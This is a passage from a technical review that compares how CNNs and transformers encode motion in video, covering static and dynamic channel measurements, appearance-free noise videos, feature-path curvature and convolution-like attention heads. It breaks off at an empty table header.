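Kowal and colleagues found that the two kinds of network differed more in how the shares changed with depth. In C2D, I3D and X3D, the shares changed little from one stage to the next. In both transformers, the dynamic share rose until about halfway through the network, then levelled off and fell slightly. The cause of this difference is unknown. The networks also received different selections of frames, and the transformer curves have a point for every layer, while the convolutional ones have five points in total.

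Specialised dynamic channels appeared mainly in the fast pathways. In the last layer, FastOnly and SlowFast's Fast pathway had many, while the other networks had mostly static and joint channels. Kowal and colleagues found no apparent difference in this respect between single-stream CNNs and transformers. The proportions of static and joint channels changed across MViT's layers but stayed stable across TimeSformer's.

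Training the two SlowFast pathways together increased the dynamic information in both. The Slow pathway's dynamic share was 3.3 percentage points higher than SlowOnly's. The main text of the 2022 paper places this increase at the second stage, but its appendix places it at the last. At the last layer, if the static correlation stayed the same, the dynamic correlation would have risen from about 0.37 to 0.56. With half as many frames in the Slow pathway, the share rose from 21.6% to 24.2%. This supports the idea that the connections between the pathways carry dynamic information from Fast to Slow.

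### The effect of the training data

Kowal and colleagues also trained SlowOnly and FastOnly on SSv2 and on Diving48, a dataset of 48 types of competition dive that differ in details such as a single rotation. The table gives the static and dynamic shares in the last layer, then the correlations calculated from those shares. The two versions of the study report different figures for SSv2.

| Training data | SlowOnly, static / dynamic | FastOnly, static / dynamic |
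|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4% / 21.4% (0.95 / 0.37) | 30.9% / 27.3% (0.70 / 0.57) |
| Diving48 | 34.0% / 23.1% (0.77 / 0.38) | 27.3% / 23.8% (0.42 / 0.28) |
| SSv2, 2022 figures | 30.7% / 28.2% (0.71 / 0.62) | 21.9% / 31.6% (0.25 / 0.61) |
| SSv2, revised figures | 32.6% / 23.6% (0.70 / 0.38) | 23.0% / 28.5% (0.25 / 0.47) |

SSv2 gives the highest dynamic shares for both networks, and FastOnly trained on SSv2 is the only case where the dynamic share exceeds the static one. In the revised figures, SlowOnly's dynamic correlation is almost the same for Kinetics and SSv2, but its static correlation is 0.95 for Kinetics and 0.70 for SSv2, so frame order makes more difference in the SSv2 network.

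The shares can be misleading on Diving48, where FastOnly has a slightly higher dynamic share than SlowOnly (23.8% against 23.1%) but a lower dynamic correlation (0.28 against 0.38). FastOnly's share is higher only because its static correlation is lower still.

Almost all of the change between the two versions is in the dynamic correlations. A different set of restyled SSv2 videos could produce this pattern, since it would leave the effect of frame order about the same. SlowOnly's dynamic correlation fell by 0.24, far more than most of the differences between datasets in the revised figures.

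Each row also uses restyled videos from its own dataset (ActivityNet for Kinetics), so the test videos change along with the training data. This can affect the results because a correlation depends on how much the videos vary. If a channel's values have a variance of 4 across videos, and restyling or shuffling adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each clip, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. If the videos are more alike and the variance across them is only 1, the same noise lowers the correlation to 0.5. Diving videos resemble one another, which might explain why Diving48 networks have many residual channels. Kowal and colleagues suggest instead that these channels encode something other than static or dynamic information.

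The low dynamic shares for Diving48 were a surprise, because its creators designed it to need long-term dynamics. They measured a dataset's scene bias, which Kowal gives in his dissertation as

$$B_{\text{scene}} = \log\frac{M}{M_{\text{rand}}}$$

where $M$ is the accuracy of an action classifier that uses only features for recognising scenes, and $M_{\text{rand}}$ is chance accuracy. Diving48 scores low, since all its videos show similar pools. But a diver's pose can still be informative in a single frame, and a scene classifier may miss it.

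As a separate check, Kowal and colleagues trained and tested both networks on shuffled frames. Accuracy fell much more on SSv2 than on Kinetics or Diving48, so they recommend SSv2 for testing whether a model captures dynamics. However, shuffling doesn't remove all dynamic information. A shuffled clip still contains all its frames, so a network could use how often each pose occurs, which is dynamic information under the papers' definition because it requires several frames.

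In I3D and SlowFast, the static and dynamic shares reached roughly their final values in the first half of training on all three datasets. On SSv2, the dynamic share soon exceeded the static share in both SlowFast pathways, while the two shares stayed about equal in I3D.

### Removing channels

To test whether a network uses these channels, Kowal and colleagues ranked the channels in the final layer of a SlowFast trained on SSv2 by static or dynamic correlation. They set the highest-ranked ones to zero and measured accuracy. Removing dynamic channels lowered accuracy the most. With 70% removed, accuracy was 5% lower than after removing the same number of static channels.

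That gap is hard to interpret. Any two selections of 70% of the channels share at least 40% of all channels, so much of the damage comes from channels in both selections. The Fast pathway has about an eighth as many channels as the Slow pathway, so most of the channels removed as "dynamic" must belong to the Slow pathway. Kowal and colleagues did not run this test on a transformer.

The researchers also removed channels from MATNet, a segmentation network that receives a colour frame and optical flow, using videos of camouflaged animals that are hard to see unless they move. In each layer they tested, removing the more common type of channel had a larger effect. In the fourth fusion layer, where the network combines its two streams, removing the most static 40% of channels reduced the overlap with the correct outlines to zero. This is odd for a task that depends on motion, and is possibly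 because the static pairs for this network differed in the direction and speed of the flow, so a channel that marks a moving animal's outline could be classified as static. The comparison with randomly removed channels was also less strict than for SlowFast, because the researchers drew those channels from near the bottom of the ranking.

### StaticDropout

Kowal and colleagues then tried to change the balance during training. Ordinary dropout switches off random channels so that a network can't depend too much on any of them. Their version, StaticDropout, switches off channels with high static correlations more often. Every 30 training steps, it compares clips with shuffled copies and gives channel $i$ a dropout weight of

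$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_{\text{static}}^i}}{\sum_k e^{r_{\text{static}}^k}}$$

A channel with a static correlation of 1 has 2.7 times the weight of one with a correlation of 0, so the preference is fairly mild. A separate dropout rate sets how many channels the method removes. A short period of fine-tuning without dropout follows training.

The table gives results for a 3D ResNet-50 with the SlowOnly design. SomethingElse is a version of SSv2 in which each action involves different objects in training and testing.

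| Dropout | Accuracy, SSv2 | Dynamic channels, SSv2 | Accuracy, SomethingElse | Dynamic channels, SomethingElse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.18% | 10.7% | 49.43% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary | 54.55% | 18.2% | 49.79% | 17.5% |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.1 | 55.19% | 56.9% | 50.38% | 34.2% |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.3 | 54.55% | 53.6% | 51.16% | 45.1% |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.5 | 54.01% | 80.0% | 50.06% | 51.4% |

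On SSv2, the proportion of dynamic channels rose from 10.7% to 80.0%, while accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point. A large change in the number of dynamic channels therefore doesn't guarantee a large change in how well the network recognises actions. Some increase in dynamic channels was expected, because the method penalises the same correlation that defines them. The network's accuracy on shuffled frames also dropped, which is more independent evidence that the network changed. On SomethingElse, the gains were largest for the rarest classes, while accuracy on the most common ones fell slightly.

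More recent methods reduce static bias by acting on the network's predictions or on separate sets of features. *ALBAR* (2025) repeats one frame to make a clip with no motion, whereas shuffling frames replaces the real motion with sudden jumps. ALBAR then reverses the training signal for the repeated-frame clip, so the network learns not to predict the action from it. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) instead trains dynamic features to be statistically independent of static ones. Neither method establishes whether attention or convolution causes more static bias.

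### What the correlations can miss

The finding that most networks favour static information depends on how strong the two changes are. If restyling altered the colours only slightly, dynamic correlations would be close to 1 and the same networks might appear to favour dynamics. Differences between networks tested on the same videos are more reliable than a result showing which kind of information a single network favours.

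The networks sampled video frames differently. Most took 8 frames, one from every 8 in the video, while FastOnly took 32, one from every 2. After a random shuffle of n frames, neighboring frames come from positions that were (n + 1)/3 steps apart on average, which is 3 steps for 8 frames and 11 for 32. Shuffling therefore disrupts FastOnly's input more, which could account for part of its lower static correlation. TimeSformer took one frame in every 32, so even its unshuffled frames were about a second apart at 30 frames per second. Its low dynamic score may be due as much to this sampling as to attention.

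Averaging over positions and times hides some motion information. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 1, 2, 3 over time when an object moves right and 3, 2, 1, 0 when it moves left. The order of the values shows the direction, but both averages are 1.5. For TimeSformer, averaging over patches could also miss information in the classification token.

Kowal and colleagues interpret correlation as a lower bound on the information shared by the two clips, assuming that the values follow a joint Gaussian distribution. For Gaussian values with correlation $r$, the shared information in bits is

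$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r^2)$$

This gives 0.21 bits at the threshold correlation of 0.5 and 1.20 bits at 0.9, so channels that pass the threshold can differ greatly in how much information they share. A correlation of −0.9 also gives 1.20 bits, but the method counts it as below the threshold. The Gaussian assumption is doubtful for CNN channels that are zero in most clips. Transformer channels can take negative values, so the approximation may not be equally good for both kinds of network.

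Shape is a bigger problem, as Kowal and colleagues acknowledge. Restyling changes a bottle's texture but leaves its outline mostly intact, and shuffling keeps the outline in every frame. A channel that detects bottle shapes can therefore pass both thresholds and count as joint without encoding any motion. C2D, for example, also had mostly static and joint channels, even though it doesn't combine frames before its final average, apart from pooling. Its joint channels probably encode shape or layout, and the same may be true of many joint channels in the other networks.

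Kowal and colleagues found only static and joint channels in VisTR, a segmentation transformer on top of a two-dimensional CNN. They suggest that attention prevents specialised dynamic channels from forming by mixing information from different tokens, but they did not test this. Their results for 3D CNNs give reason to doubt it, since most single-stream CNNs also lacked dynamic channels despite having no attention. Motion information may also be spread over many channels, as the ball test by Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich suggested for TimeSformer, and a channel that depends slightly on motion can still have a high static correlation.

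A good test would be to train a transformer and a 3D CNN on the same videos with the same closely spaced frames, then count their dynamic channels. VisTR's results suggest training data also matters. In the last layer of its encoder, dynamic channels made up 21.9% of the total after training on ordinary videos and 26.3% after training on videos in which objects often hide one another.

### Videos made of moving noise

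Another approach removes appearance from the input. Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022), in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, turned all 13,320 videos of UCF101 into moving noise. They began with one frame of random coloured pixels. For each pair of neighbouring frames in the real video, they estimated the optical flow and moved the noise pixels along it, filling any gaps with pixels from the original noise. Any single frame looks like random noise, but the action becomes visible when the video plays.

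To check that no static information remained, Ilic and colleagues trained a still-image network on single frames. Its accuracy was 65.6% on the original videos, 29.4% on pictures of the optical flow and 1.1% on the noise, which is about chance for 101 classes. The flow pictures still reveal outlines, so giving a network optical flow does not remove shape. The noise removes shape from individual frames, although movement can still make it visible over time. The noise is therefore a stricter test than restyling, which they criticise for leaving information in single frames.

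The researchers trained and tested networks on the noise videos and, separately, on the colour videos. They also showed ten people labelled examples of both kinds of video, then tested them on five actions that look alike in still frames.

| | UCF101, colour | UCF101, noise | Five actions, colour | Five actions, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 67.8% | 43.3% | 95.6% | 55.1% |
| X3D-M | 81.5% | 58.2% | 98.8% | 71.5% |
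| SlowFast | 82.9% | 55.4% | 91.0% | 70.2% |
| Slow pathway alone | 73.3% | 37.6% | 89.9% | 40.6% |
| Fast pathway alone | 50.5% | 45.9% | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| MViT | 82.9% | 39.8% | 95.1% | 22.2% |
| E2S-X3D (colour and optical flow) | 85.7% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 90.8% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 98.9% | 89.8% |

The Fast pathway lost little accuracy without appearance, while the Slow pathway lost almost half. This agrees with the channel measurements, which came from a different kind of test. MViT, the transformer, equalled SlowFast on colour videos but was 15.6 points behind it on noise. The comparison included only one transformer, so it is hard to know whether attention caused this gap. MViT also started from Kinetics weights because it didn't learn from the image weights the other networks used.

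The network's 22.2% accuracy on the five actions, where chance is 20%, is more likely due to a training problem. The network had already reached 39.8% with 101 classes, so it should have been able to separate five of them. The dataset for fine-tuning on the five actions was small, with about 116 videos per class including the test videos.

Ilic and colleagues conclude that none of the networks learns optical flow, or an equally informative substitute, unless the design includes it. Their own network, E2S-X3D, receives flow as a second input. Replacing that input with a second copy of the colour frames lowered accuracy by 30.7 points on the noise videos and 10.6 on the colour videos, so the improvement comes from the flow and not just from a larger network. Still, X3D-M recognised 58.2% of the noise videos from colour values alone, where chance is about 1%, so it must have learned a good deal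 about motion, even if that isn't equivalent to optical flow.

### Recognising actions without training on noise

Training on noise shows what a network can learn, but not whether ordinary training leads it to use motion. To test whether it does, Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, started with networks pretrained on Kinetics and trained them further only on colour videos of the same five actions, making ten passes through 409 videos. They then tested the networks on 174 other videos and on two appearance-free versions of each.

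The first version uses the noise made by Ilic and colleagues. If the camera is still, the background noise is also still, so the moving body stands out. The second version removes most of this cue. About 500 white dots on black follow the optical flow and jump to new random positions after eight frames, so the background flickers too. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, and chance accuracy is 20%.

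| | Colour | Noise | Flickering dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (22) | 98.9% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| TimeSformer | 93.9% | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| MViTv2, a later MViT | 100.0% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| SlowFast | 90.9% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| X3D, colour only | 95.5% | 24.9% | 19.7% |
| I3D | 94.7% | 33.7% | 23.0% |
| DINOv3, an image transformer | 80.7% | 24.1% | 20.3% |
| CG2-X3D (colour and optical flow) | 94.8% | 68.4% | 64.3% |
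| CG2-X3D, flow only | 76.9% | 67.6% | 60.9% |

On the flickering dots, every network not specially designed for motion scored within three points of chance, about the standard error for 174 videos. On the noise, I3D did best among these networks, but Kumar and Giese list it among the models that receive optical flow, so its result isn't good evidence for 3D convolution. SlowFast was a few points ahead of both transformers, but X3D was not. TimeSformer was no better than DINOv3, whose features Kumar and Giese averaged over frames, ignoring their order.

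Both kinds of network failed the test when trained only on colour videos, despite scoring above 90% on those videos. The test covers five actions, and the CNNs and transformers were trained with different optimisers, so small differences between networks mean little, but the failure of both kinds is clear. People had some advantages over the networks, since each clip repeated until they answered or 30 seconds had passed, and they had already seen the same clips in colour.

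The network that came closest to human accuracy, CG2-X3D, is a 3D CNN with one stream for colour and another for optical flow. A filter called a coherence gate weakens flow that doesn't match its surroundings. It gives each flow vector a length of one, then takes the length of their average in a 9 by 9 window:

$$c = \left\lVert \frac{1}{81}\sum_{y} n(y) \right\rVert$$

where $n(y)$ is the direction of motion at pixel $y$. If all the vectors point right, $c$ is 1. If three quarters point right and one quarter left, it is 0.5, and an even split gives 0. The gate blocks anything below 0.3, which removes much of the random flicker. Without it, accuracy on the dots fell from 64.3% to 33.5%. Optical flow alone was not enough for this test, and the network also needed a way to separate steady movement from flicker.

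Brain recordings provide similar evidence. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar, 2026) compares video networks with neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in object recognition. The researchers trained decoders on the neurons' responses and the networks' features for 300-millisecond natural videos, then tested them on versions that kept the objects' movement but removed texture and shape. Only the decoders using the neurons' responses still worked. On natural videos, however, video networks matched the neurons slightly better than still-image models did, especially later in the response.

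Videos without appearance could also improve the channel measurements, which examine features directly, unlike the accuracy tests. Pairing each natural video with its noise version, instead of a restyled copy, would remove the shape that both clips currently share in single frames. If a channel's correlation stayed high across such pairs, that correlation would be much harder to explain without motion.

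## How representations change from frame to frame

Kowal and colleagues averaged channels over time, which discards the order of their values. Another kind of measurement keeps the order by treating the clip as a path. At each time step, a layer's features form a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Joining the points in order gives a path that may be fairly straight or turn sharply at every step. The pixels also form a path, so researchers can compare the two to check whether the network makes the path straighter.

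### Curvature and prediction

If $r_t$ is the list of numbers at time step $t$, then

$$v_t = r_t - r_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = \arccos\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}, \qquad C = \operatorname{mean}_t\, c_t$$

The curvature $C$ is the mean angle between successive frame-to-frame changes. It is 0° for a straight line and 180° for a path that reverses direction at every step. Straightening means that $C$ is lower in the features than in the pixels.

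Suppose a bright edge moves across an image of two pixels, and a network turns each frame into two features:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Changes | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0), then (0, 1) | 90° |
| Features | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 1), then (2, 0) | 27° |

The network has reduced the curvature by 63°. The simplest way to predict frame 3 is to repeat the last change. In pixels this gives (2, 0), which makes the first pixel twice as bright as it should be and leaves the second dark. The error is 1.41, or 141% of the real change. In features the prediction is (4, 2), and the error is 1, or half the real change.

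When all steps have the same length, the error of linear prediction is $2\sin(c/2)$ steps, where $c$ is the curvature. At 60° the error is one step, the same as predicting that nothing will change. A network that lowers curvature from 100° to 80° reduces the error from 1.53 steps to 1.29, which is still worse than predicting no change.

The angle also does not depend on how far the features move, so features that barely change can have high curvature if their small changes point in unrelated directions.

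*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2026, though the paper dates from 2022) credits the measure to Hénaff and colleagues, who tested it on people in 2019. Participants saw three frames in turn, with the middle one identical to the first or the last, and said whether the first or the last was different. Their accuracy shows how different two frames look. If a path bends, the distance from its first point to its third is shorter than the two steps combined, so researchers can estimate the curvature from these judgements. Natural videos were straighter in perception than in pixels. In 2021, Hénaff and colleagues also found straightening in the primary visual cortex of macaques, though *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories* notes that the effect was substantially stronger in people. The proposed explanation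 is that a straighter path helps the brain predict what comes next.

### Nineteen video networks

In *Straightening of Natural Visual Sequences in Video DNNs*, Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen (2025) measured curvature in 13 CNNs and 6 transformers, all trained to classify actions in Kinetics-400. They ran 1,102 three-second natural videos through every network and recorded features at an early, a middle and a late layer. They gave each network its usual number and spacing of frames, and computed pixel curvature from the same frames.

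They also tested for temporal coherence, meaning that features change in an orderly way from one moment to the next. They shuffled the time steps of the features, not the video, 1,000 times and checked whether the original order had lower curvature than the shuffled orders.

| Networks | Coherent over time | Straighter than pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, X3D (three sizes), I3D, R(2+1)D, TANet, Omnisource | all layers | late layer |
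| SlowFast | all layers | early layer |
| C2D, TSN | all layers | no |
| MViT, Video Swin | all layers | no |
| UniFormer | early and middle layers | no |
| TimeSformer | no | no |

C2D and TSN are CNNs that model time only by combining features from separate frames. In most CNNs, curvature was above the pixel level in the early and middle layers and then fell, while in most transformers it stayed above the pixel level throughout.

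The contrast between the two kinds of network is unlikely to be chance. If eight of the 19 networks had straightened their late layers at random, all eight would have been CNNs only 1.7% of the time. But the networks are not independent, since three are sizes of X3D and the six transformers come from a few designs. The test for straightening also detects very small effects. If relative curvature varies between videos with a standard deviation of 10°, an average reduction of half a degree over 1,102 videos is enough for significance before correction for multiple tests. A network in the table's first row may therefore straighten videos a lot or hardly at all.

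### What the shuffling test measures

Shuffled features should have an average curvature of 120° for every network and any number of dimensions, as long as no two points coincide. The curvature at the middle of three points on a path is 180° minus the inside angle there of the triangle they form. The triangle's inside angles add up to 180°, and after shuffling each point is equally likely to be in the middle, so the average curvature is (3 × 180° − 180°)/3 = 120°.

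The test for temporal coherence therefore checks whether curvature is reliably below 120°. Zonneveld and colleagues conclude that coherence is necessary for straightening but not sufficient. When the pixel curvature is below 120°, coherence is necessary by definition, because any path straighter than the pixel path must also have a curvature below 120°. The evidence that coherence isn't sufficient is empirical, as MViT and Video Swin were coherent but didn't straighten.

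TimeSformer failed the shuffling test, which means that its features turn about as sharply as they would in random order. This could be partly due to its input. In the comparison by Kowal and colleagues, TimeSformer took one frame in every 32. At 30 frames per second, a three-second video has only three such frames, so a model that needs eight would have to repeat the video or sample it more densely. If the frames were far apart or repeated, the turns in the pixels themselves might be close to 120°. Running the shuffling test on each network's input frames would show whether they are.

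### Is locality the reason?

Zonneveld and colleagues attribute their results to locality. A 3D convolution combines neighbouring moments, so its output should change gradually. Global attention can combine any moments, however far apart, and they suggest this disturbs the match between the order of the frames and the path of the features. The best evidence comes from UniFormer, whose early and middle layers they class as local and whose late layers they class as global. Coherence disappeared only in the late layers. Training and frame sampling can't explain that difference, because they are the same for every layer of a network, but depth could, because the global layers are also the last ones.

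The comparison between transformers is weaker. Zonneveld and colleagues count MViT as a local-attention model, but MViT shortens its list of keys and values by pooling them, and each token can still attend across the whole clip. Video Swin's windows span half of a 32-frame clip and, in the last stage, the whole frame. TimeSformer, the global model, attends over time only at the same place in the frame. The three also differ in how they encode position and whether they reduce resolution in stages. Any of these differences could affect curvature. (Some heads in a global-attention model can also learn to attend locally.)

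Another possible cause is the learned vectors that mark each time step in TimeSformer. Attention may make tokens from different times similar in content, so that they differ mostly in these vectors. If the vectors are unrelated to one another, the path has a curvature of about 120° whatever the video shows. A researcher could test this by giving TimeSformer a single frame repeated eight times. The pixels wouldn't change, so any change in the features would have to come from the frames' positions in time.

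For the CNNs, smoothing is a simpler explanation of the straightening than prediction. A sequence of unrelated frames with many pixels has a curvature of about 120°. Averaging each frame with the next lowers this to 90°, and averaging the results again lowers it to about 76°. A stack of time filters that blur neighbouring frames would therefore straighten even noise, while removing information about fast motion. Comparing the features with pixels averaged over the same number of frames would show how much straightening remains beyond the effect of smoothing.

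In their follow-up poster, *Straightening of natural videos through local temporal integration*, Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen (2026) added untrained networks and report that straightening in CNNs results from training. Local filters alone therefore can't explain it. The explanation could still hold if training produces filters that mostly smooth, which random filters would rarely do.

Both reports are short conference abstracts, and no full paper seems to have followed. In the measurements, several label-trained CNNs straightened natural videos and six label-trained transformers did not. The role of locality is inferred from that pattern. A researcher could test it directly by training one transformer several times, changing only the time window.

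### Does the training objective matter?

All 19 networks learned from Kinetics labels, so the results may not apply to self-supervised transformers such as VideoMAE and V-JEPA. Work on image networks gives good reason to expect that training matters. Harrington and colleagues applied image networks to videos one frame at a time. Standard CNNs and an ordinary image transformer made the path more curved than it was in the pixels. An image transformer trained without labels by the DINO method also made the path more curved, but less so than the ordinary transformer did.

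Adversarial training changed this for both kinds of network. It adds small disturbances to the training images, chosen to cause mistakes, and trains the network to answer correctly anyway. A ResNet-50 and CrossViT, an image transformer, both straightened videos when trained this way. Toosi and Issa also found in *Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) that training for robustness to noise can produce straightening. Attention within a frame is therefore compatible with a straight path, but these networks never combine frames, so the results don't show how attention across time affects the path.

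Curvature also depends on the task a network is trained to do. Harrington and colleagues tested segmentation networks, whose outputs have to follow every movement, and found that adversarial training barely reduced their curvature. PredNet, which learns to predict the next frame, had almost the same curvature at its output as in the input video. That makes sense, because a perfect prediction has the same curvature as the frames.

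Predicting features may have a different effect, since the network can learn features that are easy to predict. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model that learns by predicting its own features, as V-JEPA does, but for simulated control tasks. On one of these tasks, PushT, successive changes in the model's features pointed in increasingly similar directions as training progressed, although the loss did not reward this. The features came to follow a straighter path than those of PLDM, a model whose loss rewards smoothness over time. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) reports even straighter paths on two tasks for a related model, which was also not trained to straighten them.

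Other researchers add a penalty for curvature to the loss. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) uses one minus the cosine of the angle between successive changes, which is 1 for a right angle and 0 for a straight line. This penalty can reduce curvature further and improve planning. All three results compare models or stages of training with one another, not features with pixels, so they don't establish straightening in the sense used for the 19 networks. Simulated tasks also have much simpler motion than natural video.

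On natural videos, the results for DINOv2 conflict. In *AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening*, Internò, Geirhos and colleagues (2025) found that DINOv2 made the paths of natural videos straighter. *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) describes DINOv2's paths as highly jagged and those of another image model, CroBo, as smooth. Internò and colleagues joined all of DINOv2's tokens into one list of 75,648 numbers per frame and sampled 24 frames over two seconds. A different choice of tokens or frame spacing could change the result, and the same is true of any comparison between a CNN and a transformer.

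Internò and colleagues mainly studied a different quantity, the extra curvature of AI-generated videos compared with natural ones. They tested 14 networks, including two video CNNs (S3D and R(2+1)D) and one video transformer (MViT). The curvature gap was largest for DINOv2, at 45°. Across the networks, the gap had almost no correlation with straightening relative to pixels (−0.13), so a network that separates real from generated videos by curvature doesn't necessarily straighten the real ones.

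The closest result for a self-supervised video transformer comes from *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026), which used statistics of the feature path, including its curvature, to identify the physically impossible video in each pair. With V-JEPA 2 features, this method was correct for 78.3% of pairs on one benchmark. The path therefore contains information about the video, but the test compares two videos and does not measure whether V-JEPA 2 straightens the path of either one. No study appears to have measured the curvature of VideoMAE or V-JEPA features relative to pixels. Doing so with the same 1,102 videos would be a fairly easy way to separate the effect of attention from that of label training.

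### Straight paths and the direction of time

Reversing a path reverses each change between frames but leaves the angles between successive changes the same. If a network's features for a door closing are its features for the door opening in reverse order, the two paths have the same curvature. Low curvature therefore can't show that a network distinguishes opening from closing, although the direction of a straight path can contain that information.

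Bagad and Zisserman (2025), in *Chirality in Action*, built a model around this idea. A small transformer receives DINOv2 features from 16 frames and produces two vectors, $z_s$ and $z_d$, which define a straight line:

$$z_t = z_s + \frac{t}{T}\, z_d$$

where $T$ is the number of frames. A decoder has to reconstruct the frame features from this line. Reversing the line changes the sign of $z_d$, so a linear classifier can use $z_d$ to tell opposite actions apart. On pairs such as folding and unfolding, this model was more accurate than VideoMAE and V-JEPA. Its transformer attends to all 16 frames at once, so global attention doesn't prevent a network from producing a straight path when the design requires one.

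In the follow-up poster, Zonneveld and colleagues cite this work as evidence that straightening helps a network distinguish opposite actions. But other results in the same study suggest that straightness isn't essential. Joining the DINOv2 features of all the frames in order, without straightening them, generally matched or beat much larger video models. The video transformers also did better than the models based on R(2+1)D, one of the CNNs that straightened natural videos in the 2025 comparison. The R(2+1)D models were trained differently in the two studies, so this result doesn't directly contradict that comparison, but it gives little support to the idea that CNNs represent the order of events better because their paths are straighter.

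## Attention heads and their resemblance to convolution filters

Zonneveld and colleagues attributed their results to the difference between local and global processing. But a transformer that can attend anywhere may still learn to attend locally. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* that, for images, attention can reproduce a convolution exactly. Yang and colleagues tested how far the heads of trained video transformers behave this way.

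### One head for each filter offset

An attention layer can reproduce a convolution filter's weighted sum if each head handles one neighbouring position. Let $x_k$ be the input vector at position $k$, $a^h_{qk}$ the attention that head $h$ gives from position $q$ to $k$, and $W^h$ the head's value matrix multiplied by its part of the output matrix. Before the residual connection, the layer's output at $q$ is

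$$y_q = \sum_h \Big(\sum_k a^h_{qk}\, x_k\Big) W^h$$

If head $h$ gives all its attention to the position at a fixed offset $\Delta_h$ from $q$, the inner sum is a single vector:

$$y_q = \sum_h x_{q+\Delta_h}\, W^h$$

This is the formula for a convolution, where $W^h$ is the filter's weights at offset $\Delta_h$. A 3 by 3 filter has nine offsets, so it needs nine heads.

To keep a head on its offset, Cordonnier and colleagues set the query and key matrices to zero, which stops the image content from affecting attention. The attention score then depends only on the offset $\delta$ between the two positions:

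$$\text{score} = -\alpha\,\lVert \delta - \Delta_h\rVert^2$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes attention sharper. On a three-dimensional grid, away from the edges, a head with $\alpha = 1$ puts 18% of its attention on its target position, and a head with $\alpha = 5$ puts 96% there.

The heads don't have to be this sharp, as long as the layer can combine their attention patterns to isolate each offset. Suppose one head attends only to the left neighbour and another divides its attention equally between left and right. Doubling the second head's output and subtracting the first's gives the right neighbour alone, and the matrices $W^h$ can include the factors $2$ and $-1$.

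The other conditions are harder for video transformers to meet. A 3 by 3 by 3 filter has 27 offsets, so the same construction needs 27 heads, but a ViT-Large layer has 16. Each head must also output at least as many channels as the convolution does. ViT-Large divides 1,024 channels among its heads, so each head outputs 64.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?*, extended the proof to image transformers whose tokens are patches. A small filter at the edge of a patch needs pixels from the neighbouring patches, so a token has to collect information from itself and its eight neighbours. Nine heads are therefore enough for the usual filter sizes, and eight are too few for some filters. (In video, the block is 3 by 3 by 3 patches, which again gives 27.) Their construction requires a position score separate from the content, so it doesn't cover models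 that only add position vectors to the tokens, as V-JEPA does. The proofs don't establish that a V-JEPA layer can reproduce any 3D convolution, though its heads could still come close to one.

### What image transformers learn

Cordonnier and colleagues also trained a transformer with six layers of nine heads on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In one version, attention depended only on relative position, and each head learned its own offset and sharpness. The positions they attended to formed a grid around the query pixel, close to it in the first two layers and further out in the deeper ones. This version reached 93.8% accuracy, the same as a small CNN. Some of its resemblance to convolution came from the design, since its attention could not depend on image content.

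In another version, attention could use both content and position. Some heads in the second and third layers still attended to a single pixel at a fixed offset, while others attended based on content. The researchers found this by averaging the attention over 100 test images. If a head's offset varied between images, the average would be blurred, so a sharp peak is good evidence of a fixed offset. This version was less accurate, at 87.1%, which they attribute to its being harder to train.

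A further experiment suggests that the network didn't need complete filters. The researchers let each head's attention take a stretched shape, then removed 15 of the 54 heads because they attended either to very thin stripes or evenly to everything. This left five of the six layers with fewer than nine heads, too few to express every 3 by 3 filter, but accuracy recovered after a few more rounds of training.

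### Measuring how local a head is

Yang and colleagues measured how far each head attends, on average, in space and in time. If $p_i$ is the centre of patch $i$ in pixels and $t_i$ its time step, then

$$d_s = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{videos},\,i} \sum_j a_{ij}\,\lVert p_j - p_i\rVert, \qquad d_t = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{videos},\,i} \sum_j a_{ij}\,|t_j - t_i|$$

A token might give 20% of its attention to itself and 80% to the patches directly beside, above and below it in the same time step. With patches 16 pixels wide, the mean spatial attention distance $d_s$ is 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 pixels and the mean temporal distance $d_t$ is 0. If attention were spread evenly over a grid of 8 × 14 × 14 tokens, $d_s$ would be about 116 pixels and $d_t$ about 2.6 steps.

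A short mean distance $d_s$ doesn't guarantee that a head is filter-like. A token that puts 90% of its attention on itself and 10% on a patch 128 pixels away also has a $d_s$ of 12.8 pixels.

### Heads that several tasks need

The study covers four self-supervised models: V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and its successor, VideoMAE V2. Yang and colleagues tested their features on four small tasks:

- Action has ten SSv2 classes, such as throwing, folding and pouring.
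- Object has nine UCF101 classes in which people play different instruments.
- Direction asks whether a hand moves an object left or right.
- Outcome asks whether an action, such as opening something, succeeds.

A head's importance is the average loss of accuracy over the trials that removed it, much like the score in VTCD. Each of the 3,000 trials removed a random 96 of a model's 384 heads, so each head was removed in roughly 750 trials. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the most important quarter of heads and, separately, the least important quarter, both ranked by importance for Action. The last column compares the most important quarter for Action with the most important quarter for Object. The two would share 24 heads by chance.

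| | Action | Object | Direction | Outcome | Heads shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
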